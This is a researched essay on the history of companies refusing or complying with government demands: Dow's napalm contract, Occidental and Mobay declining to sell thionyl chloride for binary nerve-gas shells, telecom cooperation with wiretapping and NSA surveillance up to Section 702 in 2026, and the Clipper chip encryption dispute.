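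Doan's position was more serious than "only following orders", because he accepted that Dow was responsible for its choice. For this reason, Contakes and Jashinsky think the comparison with the German suppliers was unfair. One of those suppliers, Bruno Tesch, learned that the SS was using his firm's pesticide in gas chambers, kept selling it, and argued that the killing would have gone ahead without him.

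Doan's test for when Dow should refuse was nevertheless very hard to meet, because it depended on whether the government as a whole was legitimate, and a legitimate democracy can still use a particular weapon badly. Dow relied mostly on the government's word about how napalm was used. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara assured the company in a letter that American forces did not use it indiscriminately. Dow was also reassured by doctors who had reported few or no napalm burns in Vietnamese hospitals.

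Dow did not press the military about its rules of engagement, which allowed attacks on villagers who neither moved to government-run settlements nor tried to expel communist fighters. An officer could follow these rules carefully, and McNamara could truthfully call the bombing discriminate, even as napalm fell on people most outsiders would consider civilians. Contakes and Jashinsky regard Dow's failure to question the rules as its main failure. They partly blame the tone of the dispute, since Dow's executives found the protesters rude and often incoherent and did not look for the best version of their argument.

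In 1969 Doan told protesters that he would do all he could to get Dow out of the contract if they could prove napalm was hitting mainly civilians. The offer was probably sincere, but at least one protester privately wondered what evidence would ever convince him. Students had no access to bombing records, and the Pentagon, which did, had already given Dow its answer.

### Did protest make Dow stop?

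Dow stopped making napalm in 1969, but the timing is weak evidence that the protests were the reason. On 6 May 1968, after nearly two years of demonstrations, opponents of the war lectured Dow's board on what napalm did to people. The board voted to renew the contract. Also in 1968, a doctors' group that owned Dow shares asked for a shareholder vote on napalm, and the request ended in a lawsuit. By early 1969, when the contract was close to ending, infighting and exhaustion had weakened the student groups.

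The protests do not seem to have cost Dow much money either. In late 1967 Doan could find no effect on sales, and job interviews were running ahead of the year before. Some shareholders had sold their stock in protest, and Doan worried that Dow was becoming known as the napalm company and might have lost some future scientists without knowing it. Dow later reported that recruitment had held steady throughout the campaign. The Global Nonviolent Action Database scores the campaign zero out of six for achieving its demands.

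Dow's napalm contract expired in May 1969, according to Time, and the company lost its bid for the next one in June, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Another company took over the supply but never became well known for it. American forces and their South Vietnamese allies went on using napalm, so Dow's departure had no obvious effect on the war.

A more flattering explanation, rumoured at the time, is that Dow lost on purpose by choosing not to bid competitively. Contakes and Jashinsky report that Dow's official history contains no evidence of this. That is weak evidence against the rumour, because Dow had told the public that failing to supply the troops was "unthinkable" and would have been embarrassed to admit that it had changed its mind. A deliberately high bid is also hard to distinguish from an honest one that failed.

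Dow told so few people it had stopped making napalm that students at Notre Dame locked up a Dow recruiter over it months later. If Dow had quit to escape the protests, it would have wanted the protesters to know, but an announcement might have looked like surrender, so its silence does not settle why it stopped. Most likely, Dow lost a small contract that it had little reason to fight for. The protests may have made it less eager to keep the contract, but the evidence does not show that they made it stop.

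### The Army runs out of thionyl chloride

Thionyl chloride is an ordinary industrial chemical used to make pesticides and plastics. The Army needed it for sarin, a nerve agent that can kill within minutes. In the 1980s the Army was replacing its old chemical weapons with "binary" artillery shells, which held two less dangerous chemicals in separate canisters. The canisters burst only after the shell was fired, allowing the chemicals to mix. The Army planned to store one canister away from the rest of the shell to guard against theft and accidental mixing.

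In November 1969, after protests over the use of chemicals in Vietnam, President Richard Nixon stopped the production of chemical weapons. *Chemische bedreiging in de negentiger jaren* (1990), a Dutch-language study of the chemical threat, points out that the armed forces had by then completed their existing programmes, so the halt had little effect on them at first. President Ronald Reagan asked to restart production in 1982. Congress repeatedly cut the funding until 1985, and Vice-President George H. W. Bush broke ties in the programme's favour in some of the decisive Senate votes. Production resumed in 1987.

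Chemical companies had also been reluctant for some time. Karen Winzoski, a political scientist, traced the industry's change of mind through its trade journals, and HuffPost's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?* summarises her findings. In December 1981 the Army invited manufacturers to bid to supply chemicals needed to make sarin. The Pentagon also asked large firms whether they would make a component of VX, another nerve agent. All of them refused, so the government paid for its own plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

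The Army now made the chemicals itself, so it no longer depended on companies that would not produce weapon components, but it still had to buy raw materials. Its supply of thionyl chloride, left over from the 1950s, ran out in January 1990. It turned to Occidental Chemical, a subsidiary of Occidental Petroleum, and to Mobay, the Pittsburgh subsidiary of the German chemical company Bayer. Both refused, citing company policies against sales that would contribute to chemical weapons. Mobay's spokesman, Gerd Wilcke, told Time that it was "not ethical" to deal in products that might be used in such weapons.

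Defense officials said that no other American company produced thionyl chloride commercially, according to the Roanoke Times' *Pentagon Demanding Chemical* (1990), a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* story. But a Pentagon spokesman, Bob Hall, said that there were other potential sources, though he would not name them or say whether they could deliver, according to the Roanoke Times' *Pentagon May Force Gas Sales* (1990), from the Associated Press. Newsweek's *A Chemical Reaction* (1990) described Occidental and Mobay as the only American firms that made it in the quantity required, which probably explains the difference. The Army apparently did not try to buy it abroad.

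The Army wanted 160,000 pounds, or about 73 metric tons, and had until June 2 to find it or risk losing money that Congress had set aside for the programme. An online transcript of the Newsweek article gives the sum as "547 million", with no dollar sign, but this is almost certainly $47 million with the dollar sign misread as a five. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990), a report by Congress's audit office, shows that Congress appropriated exactly $47 million for the shells in fiscal year 1990. It had appropriated only $224.2 million for them in five years, so $547 million for one year is implausible.

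### Why Occidental and Mobay refused

The companies' explanation is more convincing than many, partly because neither cited potential liability, an obvious commercial reason to refuse. Chemical makers had settled the Agent Orange claims only six years earlier. The companies also turned down a customer ready to buy a product they already sold.

The sale was small, however, and refusing it was good for the companies' reputations, and Winzoski gives considerable weight to both points. By 1989 the American chemical industry was worth $295 billion a year, while the government's most recent offer for the binary project was $124.5 million, much of it for state-run plants. She also thinks the industry had learned from Vietnam that weapons work could damage a company's reputation. Decades later, the editor of one trade journal recalled how badly students had treated a Dow recruiter over napalm. If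 Winzoski is right, the protests had more effect on the companies that watched them than on Dow.

Each company also had its own reasons for caution. Occidental had bought Hooker Chemical, whose buried toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State led to one of the country's worst pollution scandals. Mobay's parent, Bayer, had once been part of IG Farben, the German combine whose chemists discovered sarin in 1938. By 1990 investigators in Cologne were examining whether Bayer had sold Iran equipment that could be used to make chemical weapons. Newsweek suggested that this made Mobay particularly reluctant to sell thionyl chloride for military use.

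The investigation complicates Mobay's moral claim. If Bayer did sell the equipment, the group had not followed Mobay's rule everywhere, although Mobay's own policy may still have been sincere. The investigation also gave Bayer a legal and reputational motive for refusing that did not depend on whether anyone at Mobay cared about nerve gas.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

On March 27, 1990, the Pentagon confirmed that it was considering forcing the companies to sell. Officials said the DPA gave them the power to do so. The Commerce Department was responsible for enforcing the act. Its spokesman, Robert Kaylor, said only that the matter was under review.

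Like the solvent maker in the previous section's example, Occidental and Mobay would probably have had to argue that a ban on weapons use was one of their regular terms of sale. The Commerce Department had overridden a use restriction of Monsanto's in 1972, and the Army had a much stronger claim to be buying for national defence than the manufacturer that wanted Monsanto's chemical. The government would probably have had the better case, but the companies' argument was not hopeless, since no court had ruled on it.

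The evidence strongly suggests that the government never issued an order. On March 28 the Associated Press reported that the Commerce Department had not yet directed the companies to sell, and that morning's newspapers described only a threat. An index to the Congressional Record, govinfo's *Chemical Warfare*, lists House remarks from the same day under the Defense Department's "actions against certain manufacturers" of the ingredient, which could suggest that officials had already acted. But Newsweek reported in its April 23 issue that the Pentagon was still "considering" the law. In September GAO reported that the Army was having trouble getting enough thionyl chloride, which would be odd if the two main producers had received a binding order in the spring.

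Winzoski gives the most direct account of why the Pentagon did not invoke the Act. As HuffPost summarises it, the Pentagon realised that the companies would use a court case to show Americans who was really responsible for chemical weapons. This is plausible, but it is an inference about what officials were thinking. They may instead have run out of time, because within about two months the president had agreed to stop making the shells.

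Officials spoke of invoking the Act as a future step, so the Army's original requests were probably not rated orders, which the companies would already have had a duty to accept.

### The agreement of June 1, 1990

The threat embarrassed the administration, which was asking foreign companies to refuse to sell chemical-weapon ingredients, as Occidental and Mobay had done. In autumn 1989 President Bush had called at the United Nations for worldwide chemical disarmament. Three months later the Commerce Department banned American firms from selling chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. Washington had also pressed a German and an Indian firm to abandon a sale of 257 tons of thionyl chloride to Iran, more than three times the amount the Army now wanted. Dante Fascell, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the dispute put the United States "in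 a tough position with other countries".

The administration's policy was to keep producing chemical weapons until a global ban took effect. It kept to that policy in the autumn of 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed that both countries stop at once. But in May 1990 it offered to halt production. Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed an agreement on June 1, the day before the Army's deadline for finding the chemical.

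The agreement, reproduced in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (1990), required each country to begin destroying its stockpile by the end of 1992 and to cut it to 5,000 metric tons by the end of 2002. That limit was about a fifth of what the United States admitted to having. The ban on production applied only once the agreement entered into force, which the Pentagon did not expect before early 1991.

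In July, before the agreement took effect, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney withdrew the request for about $140 million for new production of chemical shells and bombs and told the military to prepare to mothball the plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. He also cancelled tests of the Bigeye, a binary bomb with a history of technical trouble. Existing contracts for the shells could continue until they were completed or the agreement took effect, whichever came first.

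Cheney's decision mattered more than the treaty's legal ban. GAO (1991) found that the two governments had still not agreed on inspection procedures by September 1991. The agreement never came into force, and a global treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, overtook it in 1993. But the United States ended its binary programmes in 1990, so the Army no longer needed thionyl chloride. The accord therefore ended the dispute before anyone had tested whether the DPA could compel a company to sell an ingredient for a weapon it objected to.

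### Did the refusals stop the weapon?

Winzoski concludes that the companies left Bush no option except disarmament, and that his concession to Gorbachev was a necessity he presented as a compromise. The sequence of events gives her argument some support. Bush rejected a halt in the autumn of 1989. The Army ran out of thionyl chloride in January, the companies refused to sell it more, and in May Bush offered the halt he had rejected.

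The government still had another option, the DPA, which it never tried. Thionyl chloride was only one of the programme's problems. Congress had barred the Army from spending the $47 million until the Marquardt Company, which made the canisters, was delivering fast enough to clear its backlog by October 1. By the end of June the Army had accepted that Marquardt would miss the deadline. At the end of August Marquardt had delivered only 40.5 percent of one component for the 1988 programme and 78 percent of another. The Army also had to show that its new production lines at Pine Bluff worked, and it had not finished testing them. GAO's findings suggest that the Army could not have met the conditions for spending the money even with all the thionyl chloride it wanted.

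Congress might well have ended the programme anyway. A Senate aide told the Los Angeles Times that it almost certainly would have cancelled the weapons if Cheney had not. Political change in Eastern Europe had also made a chemical war there much less likely, which weakened the original case for the shells. The refusals probably made an already weak programme harder to defend and a halt easier for Bush to offer, but it is much less likely that they forced his decision.

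Still, the refusals by Occidental and Mobay achieved more than Dow's departure from napalm. Neither company seems to have suffered any penalty, and the government did not get the chemical from another supplier in time to use it.

### Why the two cases ended differently

The availability of other suppliers made a large difference. Dow was the sole producer of napalm in 1967, but other companies had made it recently, and the military found another supplier when Dow's contract ended. Thionyl chloride needed a specialised chemical plant, and both of the large American producers, Occidental and Mobay, refused to supply it. If only one had refused, the Army could have bought from the other. There is no sign that the two companies coordinated.

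The two weapons also differed in how much soldiers depended on them. American soldiers, many of them conscripts, used napalm daily and wrote to Dow that it was saving their lives. Refusing would have meant telling those men to do without it. Nobody was using the binary shells, and the Army already had a stockpile of about 25,000 tons of older chemical weapons. The Pentagon defended the new shells as a deterrent, but Congress had resisted them for years and the president wanted a world without such weapons. Doan's argument about supplying what soldiers need in wartime would have had little force in 1990.

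Occidental and Mobay therefore took a smaller moral and political risk by refusing than Dow would have taken. They could say they were applying their own government's policy on chemical weapons more consistently than the Army was. American pressure on the German and Indian firms had made it hard for officials to argue that a responsible company should sell thionyl chloride for nerve gas. But the White House and the Pentagon both wanted napalm, so Dow would have had to rely on its own judgment of how the military was using it.

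A company's distance from the weapon does not explain much about who refused. Dow made napalm itself and did not refuse. Occidental and Mobay refused even though they sold only a general-purpose ingredient, which the Army would have had to process before it became part of a weapon. Their policies required them to consider only the type of weapon, so the decision was fairly simple once they knew who the buyer was. Doan wanted to judge how napalm was being used, which required facts that mostly came from the Pentagon.

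Having a German parent probably made Mobay's refusal firmer, since Bayer could hardly supply the American nerve gas programme while German investigators were looking into its sales to Iran. But Occidental, which was American-owned and faced no such investigation, also turned the Army down.

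## What happened when telephone and internet companies resisted wiretapping?

In 1928 the American telephone industry asked the Supreme Court to rule against wiretapping. Federal agents enforcing Prohibition had tapped the telephones of Roy Olmstead, who ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle, and prosecutors used what the agents overheard to convict him. The agents had no warrant, and they did not need the telephone company's help because they attached their own wires to its lines.

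In *Motion of counsel for The Pacific Telephone and Telegraph Company*, Rupp, Bracelen and colleagues argued on behalf of AT&T and other telephone companies that the taps were unreasonable searches under the Fourth Amendment. They wrote that a telephone system exists to let two people talk as privately as if they were together in one of their homes. Tapping one line exposes everyone who calls it, and the Bell System by then connected more than 18 million telephones. They thought wiretapping made the open-ended search warrants of colonial times look like "the puniest instruments of tyranny and oppression". They accepted that a few criminals might escape if wiretapping were barred.

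The companies' side lost five to four. Chief Justice William Howard Taft held that the Fourth Amendment applied only to invasions of a person's house or belongings, according to the Federal Judicial Center, and the Court kept that view until 1967. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, suggests that the companies had a business motive, since customers value a telephone less if they fear the government is listening. The companies also gave up little by filing the brief, because no official had asked them for anything they could refuse.

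### Thirty years of telegrams

In August 1945 the Army's signals intelligence agency asked the companies that carried international telegrams for access to foreign governments' messages. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal in peacetime, but the companies agreed, provided that the attorney general personally promised to protect them from lawsuits and that officials tried at once to make the interception legal. This account comes from *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a report by the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976.

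In 1947 the companies met James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, to discuss whether to continue. Officials told them that President Truman and his attorney general approved, and that they would not face criminal liability during that administration. The companies got the same assurance in 1949, with a reminder that it could not bind later administrations. The Church Committee found no evidence that they asked for it again, though the programme, Operation SHAMROCK, ran for another 26 years.

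The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's eavesdropping service, took over the programme after the agency was created in 1952. In later years its analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month. RCA Global and ITT World Communications gave the NSA most of their international traffic and let it choose what to read. Western Union International sorted its own traffic and handed over only the telegrams of certain foreign targets and everything sent to one country, according to testimony before the Church Committee (1975). This suggests that the other two companies could have given less.

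All three companies had understood at the start that the government wanted only foreign targets' messages. But the NSA also searched the telegrams for names on its watch lists, which by the late 1960s included Americans active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. The agency never told the companies about these searches, and they apparently never asked. They had worried about their own liability, and the promise that settled that concern did not protect the people whose telegrams they were copying.

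The government ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, while Congress was investigating it, and never prosecuted the companies. Partly in response to such abuses, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978. The act created a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to approve wiretaps of suspected foreign agents inside the United States.

### New York Telephone and the All Writs Act

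In March 1976 a federal judge authorised the FBI to use pen registers, which record the numbers someone dials but not the conversation, on two telephones in New York. The FBI suspected that an illegal gambling business was using them. The judge also ordered the New York Telephone Company to help, in return for payment. The company told the agents where to find the right wires but refused to lease them the spare lines they needed to run the device out of sight. It suggested that they string their own cable from the apartment where the telephones were. The agents searched the neighbourhood for four days and found no way to do that without alerting the suspects.

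New York Telephone argued that the FBI needed a full wiretap order and that no law allowed a judge to make the company help. The government relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the order to assist.

Justice Byron White wrote that courts could not impose unreasonable burdens on outsiders, but that the burden here was reasonable. The company was closely connected to the case because the suspects were using its lines. Its help took little effort, the FBI would pay for it, and the surveillance could not have succeeded without it. White also thought the order fit what Congress wanted, because Congress had already required telephone companies to help with full wiretaps.

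Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, read the Act as letting a court protect its own ability to decide cases, but not recruit private companies for police investigations. He found this order fairly harmless, and suspected that the company welcomed losing because it would profit from future orders. But he worried about how later courts might use the power.

The decision leaves some room for a company to object on moral grounds. White noted that New York Telephone could hardly find pen registers offensive, since it regularly used them to check bills and detect fraud. It was also a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. A company that had never done similar work, and had a settled policy against it, could argue that its case was different. Apple made a version of that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted its help to unlock an iPhone.

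### Qwest

On February 27, 2001, Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive of the Denver telephone company Qwest, went to NSA headquarters in Maryland. He and James Payne, who handled Qwest's government business, expected to discuss Groundbreaker, a project to modernise the agency's computer systems. NSA officials also made another request. Nacchio believed it was improper and illegal and repeatedly refused it, according to court documents described by CBS News. CBS put the value of the project under discussion at $100 million.

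The NSA's request remains unclear because censors blacked it out throughout the documents. EFF, a digital rights group that was suing AT&T over surveillance, described it as a demand for customers' data without a warrant. This may be right, but the redacted text doesn't confirm it. According to a press report carried by LawFuel, Nacchio had earlier spoken of refusing a request for customers' call records in late 2001, after the September 11 attacks. Accounts of Qwest often merge the two requests, though they may have been for different things.

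In 2006, Nacchio's lawyer said that Nacchio had asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority for the later request, and refused it after learning that it did not and concluding that handing over the records would break federal privacy law. A blogger's close reading of the court filings, emptywheel's *Update on the Government’s Response to Nacchio* (2007), points out that Qwest's general counsel had also judged the February request illegal. Payne told investigators that the NSA kept raising its request for years, and that Nacchio seemed willing to agree if someone could find a legal way to do it.

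Qwest therefore refused on narrow legal grounds. Nacchio left the February meeting still willing to work on Groundbreaker, according to emptywheel's *What Nacchio Tells Us About the NSA* (2007). He had been meeting officials from secret agencies since late 1997 and wanted more of their business. He may also have had moral objections to spying on customers, but the documents contain little evidence of them.

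#### The insider trading case

Much of this became public because prosecutors charged Nacchio with insider trading. They said he had sold $52 million of Qwest stock in April and May 2001 while knowing that the company's finances were in trouble. He replied that he had been optimistic because he knew Qwest expected to win secret government contracts. To explain why the contracts never arrived, he said the NSA had withheld work worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of his refusal.

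The trial judge, Edward Nottingham, kept most of this from the jury. He would have let Nacchio testify that he went to the meeting to discuss Groundbreaker and left hopeful about revenue from the NSA. But he barred Nacchio from describing what else happened there or arguing that the agency had retaliated, according to defence papers quoted in ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*. Nottingham also said that Nacchio would have to testify himself to raise the classified defence, according to a news report copied in Infowarrior's *Documents*. Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio’s trial, defense and conviction* recounts that his lawyers thought cross-examination too risky and did not call him. In April 2007 the jury convicted him on 19 of 42 counts, and he received a six-year sentence.

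In March 2008 a panel of the federal appeals court in Denver voted two to one to order a new trial. It held that Nottingham had wrongly excluded an expert witness on Nacchio's pattern of stock sales, an issue unrelated to the NSA. The panel was not persuaded by the classified defence, reasoning that an executive who trades while holding both secret bad news and secret good news has misused inside information twice, and that the good news does not cancel out the bad. The full appeals court reinstated the conviction in February 2009, five to four, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October. A judge later shortened the sentence by two months.

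#### What the evidence supports

People often say the government jailed a Qwest executive for refusing to spy. This combines three claims: that Qwest refused, that the NSA punished the company for it, and that the executive's prosecution was part of the punishment.

The evidence that Qwest refused is good. Payne's account supports Nacchio's, and Payne had less reason to invent it. In its filing, the prosecution did not deny that the NSA had made the request. This is weaker than an admission, as emptywheel noted in correcting its first reading, because prosecutors may have preferred to argue about the contracts.

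Whether the NSA retaliated is much less clear. A government filing unsealed in October 2007 shows that Qwest was one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the Eagle Alliance, the group of companies that won the Groundbreaker contract in July 2001. Law360's *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* reported that the unsealed papers refuted Nacchio's claim. They do undermine the simplest version of it, that the NSA shut Qwest out of the project. But Qwest's share as a vendor might have been much smaller than it had hoped for, and Nacchio said the company had also lost other secret work.

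The prosecutors had also written the filing in February 2007, so they could not address the fuller claims that Nacchio made from July onwards. The NSA would not comment, and Nottingham's rulings kept the allegation from being tested before a jury. Retaliation is possible, but Nacchio did not prove it, and companies also lose contracts for ordinary reasons.

The evidence is weakest for a link between the prosecution and the refusal. Nacchio again claimed there was one after his release in 2013. By that time, leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had shown that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records. The leaks made Nacchio's account of the request more believable, but they revealed nothing about why prosecutors charged him. A grand jury indicted him in December 2005, nearly five years after the meeting. Qwest had already restated more than $2 billion in revenue, and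 its former chief financial officer had pleaded guilty to insider trading. Former colleagues testified that Nacchio's public forecasts did not match the serious concerns inside the company. The government had ample reason to prosecute him regardless of any NSA request.

### The companies that complied

After September 11, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect communications without going through the FISA court. His administration considered the court's procedures too burdensome and claimed other legal authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Some telephone companies cooperated, and customers sued after the programme became public in December 2005.

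The best-known lawsuit was *Hepting v. AT&T*, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) brought in January 2006. It relied on Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, who described equipment in a San Francisco building that copied internet traffic and sent it to a room the NSA controlled. The government asked the judge, Vaughn Walker, to dismiss the case, arguing that it would expose state secrets. Walker refused, and wrote that no reasonable company could have believed that surveillance on the scale the customers alleged was legal. Dozens of similar lawsuits were under way, and federal law set minimum damages for each customer, so the companies could have owed billions of dollars.

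Congress protected the companies from these lawsuits in July 2008. The FISA Amendments Act required judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that it met one of several conditions. Two of these were that the company had not helped at all, or that it had helped with a counterterrorism programme the president authorised between September 2001 and January 2007, after receiving written assurance that the programme was lawful. A judge could check only whether substantial evidence supported the certification, not whether the surveillance had been legal.

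Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency. The companies could not inspect the government's secret legal reasoning, and secrecy rules kept them from defending themselves in court. Supporters warned that losing the lawsuits would make companies hesitate the next time officials needed help quickly. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had seen the letters sent to the companies, reported that every letter described the programme as lawful and authorised by the president.

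Opponents replied that the law already protected a company that had received a court order or a proper certification from the attorney general, so a company needed the new immunity only if it had cooperated without either. Qwest's refusal also weakened the claim that companies had no real choice, since its lawyers had asked for legal authority and said no when they didn't get it. The Senate rejected a motion to remove immunity from the bill, 32 to 66.

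Walker dismissed the lawsuits in June 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to review it the next year. The companies did better than the makers of Agent Orange, who had to pay for their own settlement, and better than the telegraph companies of 1945, whose protection depended on one administration keeping its promise.

Opponents had the stronger argument on incentives. A company that checks whether a request is legal risks annoying an important customer. If Congress later excuses the companies that did not check, the careful company has taken that risk for nothing. The point about emergencies has some force, but it is hard to apply to a programme that ran for more than five years.

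### Yahoo's secret case

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that authorized some of this surveillance. It let officials order communications companies to help monitor people reasonably believed to be abroad, without a court order for each person. That November the government began sending these orders, called directives, to Yahoo, then one of the largest email providers.

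Yahoo refused to comply with the directives, arguing that they violated its users' Fourth Amendment rights. The FISA court found the directives lawful and ordered Yahoo to comply. The Justice Department asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day if Yahoo kept refusing, although the judge was less specific about the amount, according to Talking Biz News. Yahoo's outside lawyers later said that the government wanted the fine to double every week. On those terms, Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and about $446 million after eight. Yahoo began to comply in May 2008 and appealed.

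The appeals court for FISA cases, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, ruled against Yahoo on August 22, 2008. It accepted that Yahoo could argue on behalf of its users, who could not defend themselves because they did not know about the surveillance. But it held that the government does not need a warrant to gather foreign intelligence from people it reasonably believes are abroad, as long as the surveillance is reasonable overall. Yahoo had warned that officials might make mistakes and collect Americans' messages, but the judges thought the government's internal safeguards were good enough.

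The court published an edited opinion in January 2009 without naming Yahoo. For more than four years after the ruling, the company received neither public credit for its challenge nor public criticism for complying. The government released many of the case's documents on September 11, 2014, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Oral Argument Transcript from the Protect America Act Litigation*. Ron Bell, Yahoo's general counsel, said then that the company "had to fight every step of the way", according to WFAE's *U.S. Threatened To Fine Yahoo $250K A Day* (2014).

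Yahoo's defeat also made refusal harder for others. With the court's permission, the government showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. The Washington Post reported that Yahoo itself became one of the first companies to supply PRISM, the NSA programme that collected data from American internet firms. The challenge was still useful because it forced the government to defend the directives before judges, which the telegraph companies had never done.

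### What a provider can do today

A provider's options depend on whether officials have made a request or issued an order. Qwest received a request and could turn it down without breaking any law. A provider in that position today often has to refuse, because federal law limits what it may disclose voluntarily and lets customers sue if it exceeds those limits. Yahoo received a legal order, so it could contest it but could not simply decline.

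Since 2008, Congress has based much foreign intelligence collection on orders to companies rather than requests. Section 702 of FISA, part of the same law that granted immunity, replaced the Protect America Act. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit their surveillance procedures to the FISA court. If the court approves them, the government can order providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. Section 702 surveillance had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

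In 2024 Congress extended the law to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, though it exempted places such as homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice who campaigns for limits on surveillance, told Congress that the change covered a "dizzying range" of businesses. Data centres and office landlords might now receive directives, and few of them have lawyers who know the FISA court.

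Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but the FISA court had already approved a year of surveillance in March. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that companies must comply with directives issued under that approval until the directives expire. Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

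A provider that objects to a directive can ask the FISA court to change it or set it aside. The provider has to show that the directive is unlawful or falls outside the statute, so a moral objection is not enough. Goitein said in WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* that the court has 30 days to resolve the challenge. According to the same piece, not complying could cost a provider $250,000 a day. If the provider loses, it can appeal, as Yahoo did. If it still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt. A provider that complies is paid for its help and protected from lawsuits over it.

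Some commentators thought providers might use the lapse to stop cooperating. The Brennan Center replied that providers had "zero incentive" to do so, because they kept their legal protection if they complied and risked heavy fines if they refused. The group wants Congress to reform the law, so it has a reason to play down the danger of a lapse, but the Congressional Research Service reads the statute the same way. The FISA court had also decided a very similar question in Yahoo's case, holding that directives issued under the Protect America Act remained in effect after the law expired in February 2008.

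In November 2026 supporters of Section 702 in both parties were trying to revive it before a new Congress took office. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and other critics wanted major reforms first, including a requirement that officials get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. By November 18 Congress had not settled whether the bill would include Section 702.

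That kind of warrant requirement would restrain officials after they had the data, without giving providers any new right to withhold it. If Congress passes nothing before the current approval expires, the government will generally have to seek a separate order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Those orders can also compel a company to help, but a judge would at least have examined each case.

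A provider can also limit what user data it can hand over. In October 2026 a grand jury in a criminal case demanded information from Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Signal produced only the times the account was created and last connected, because it had nothing else, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Limiting data this way protects users better than a lawsuit the provider will probably lose, although people who lose a password or a device may also lose their data. The protection lasts only while the government cannot make the provider redesign its product, as the FBI tried to do with Apple, or surrender its keys, as it tried to do with the email service Lavabit.

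## What happened when makers of encryption refused to weaken it?

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a secret value, in effect a very large number. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes encryption as combining this value with a message to produce text that means nothing to outsiders. Computer scientists measure keys in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper would have to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

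If an email company holds the keys to its customers' messages, a court can order it to unlock them. With end-to-end encryption, only the customers' devices hold the keys, so the company has no readable messages to hand over. Governments that want access have often proposed key escrow, in which a third party stores a copy of each key and releases it to officials who have legal permission. Critics call this a back door, a term for any deliberate way around the encryption, including a hidden flaw or a special piece of software.

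### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. *Nervous System*, a short history by the consulting firm BRG, reports that the FBI's director, William Sessions, telephoned AT&T's chief executive, Robert Allen. AT&T agreed to use a government chip instead if the government made key escrow a national standard.

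The government also promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each, and AT&T recalled the original model. Blaze, a computer scientist who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, describes this in the memoir *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The president directed the attorney general to pay for the devices from a fund of forfeited assets, according to the White House's *Presidential Decision Directives* (1993).

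The administration announced the chip, called Clipper, on April 16, 1993. The NSA had designed the chip's encryption method and kept it classified. Two Clipper telephones would agree on a new key for each call. Before the conversation began, each chip would send a short block of data containing a copy of that key, encrypted with a second key unique to the chip. The government would split each chip's unique key in two and keep one half at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the other at the Treasury.

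Investigators with permission for a wiretap would record the call and read the chip's serial number from the block of data. They would then show their authorisation to both agencies and combine the two halves to unlock the call, which neither agency could do alone.

Manufacturers were free to ignore Clipper. But the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) left open whether the administration might restrict stronger encryption if the plan failed, calling this "a fundamental policy question" for a later review. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* describes documents obtained by a privacy group that show the FBI had already concluded that encryption like Clipper's had to be compulsory. The documents support companies' suspicion that the voluntary scheme was a first step toward a compulsory one.

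NIST received 320 public comments on the Clipper chip, of which only two were favourable. Many people did not trust the government to hold their keys. Manufacturers disliked having to buy an expensive chip from a single supplier when software could increasingly do the same job. The design was also classified, so outsiders could not check it. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose a code the government could read. Twenty-six computer companies criticised the plan's economics through their trade association, including AT&T, the only company ever to make a full product based on Clipper.

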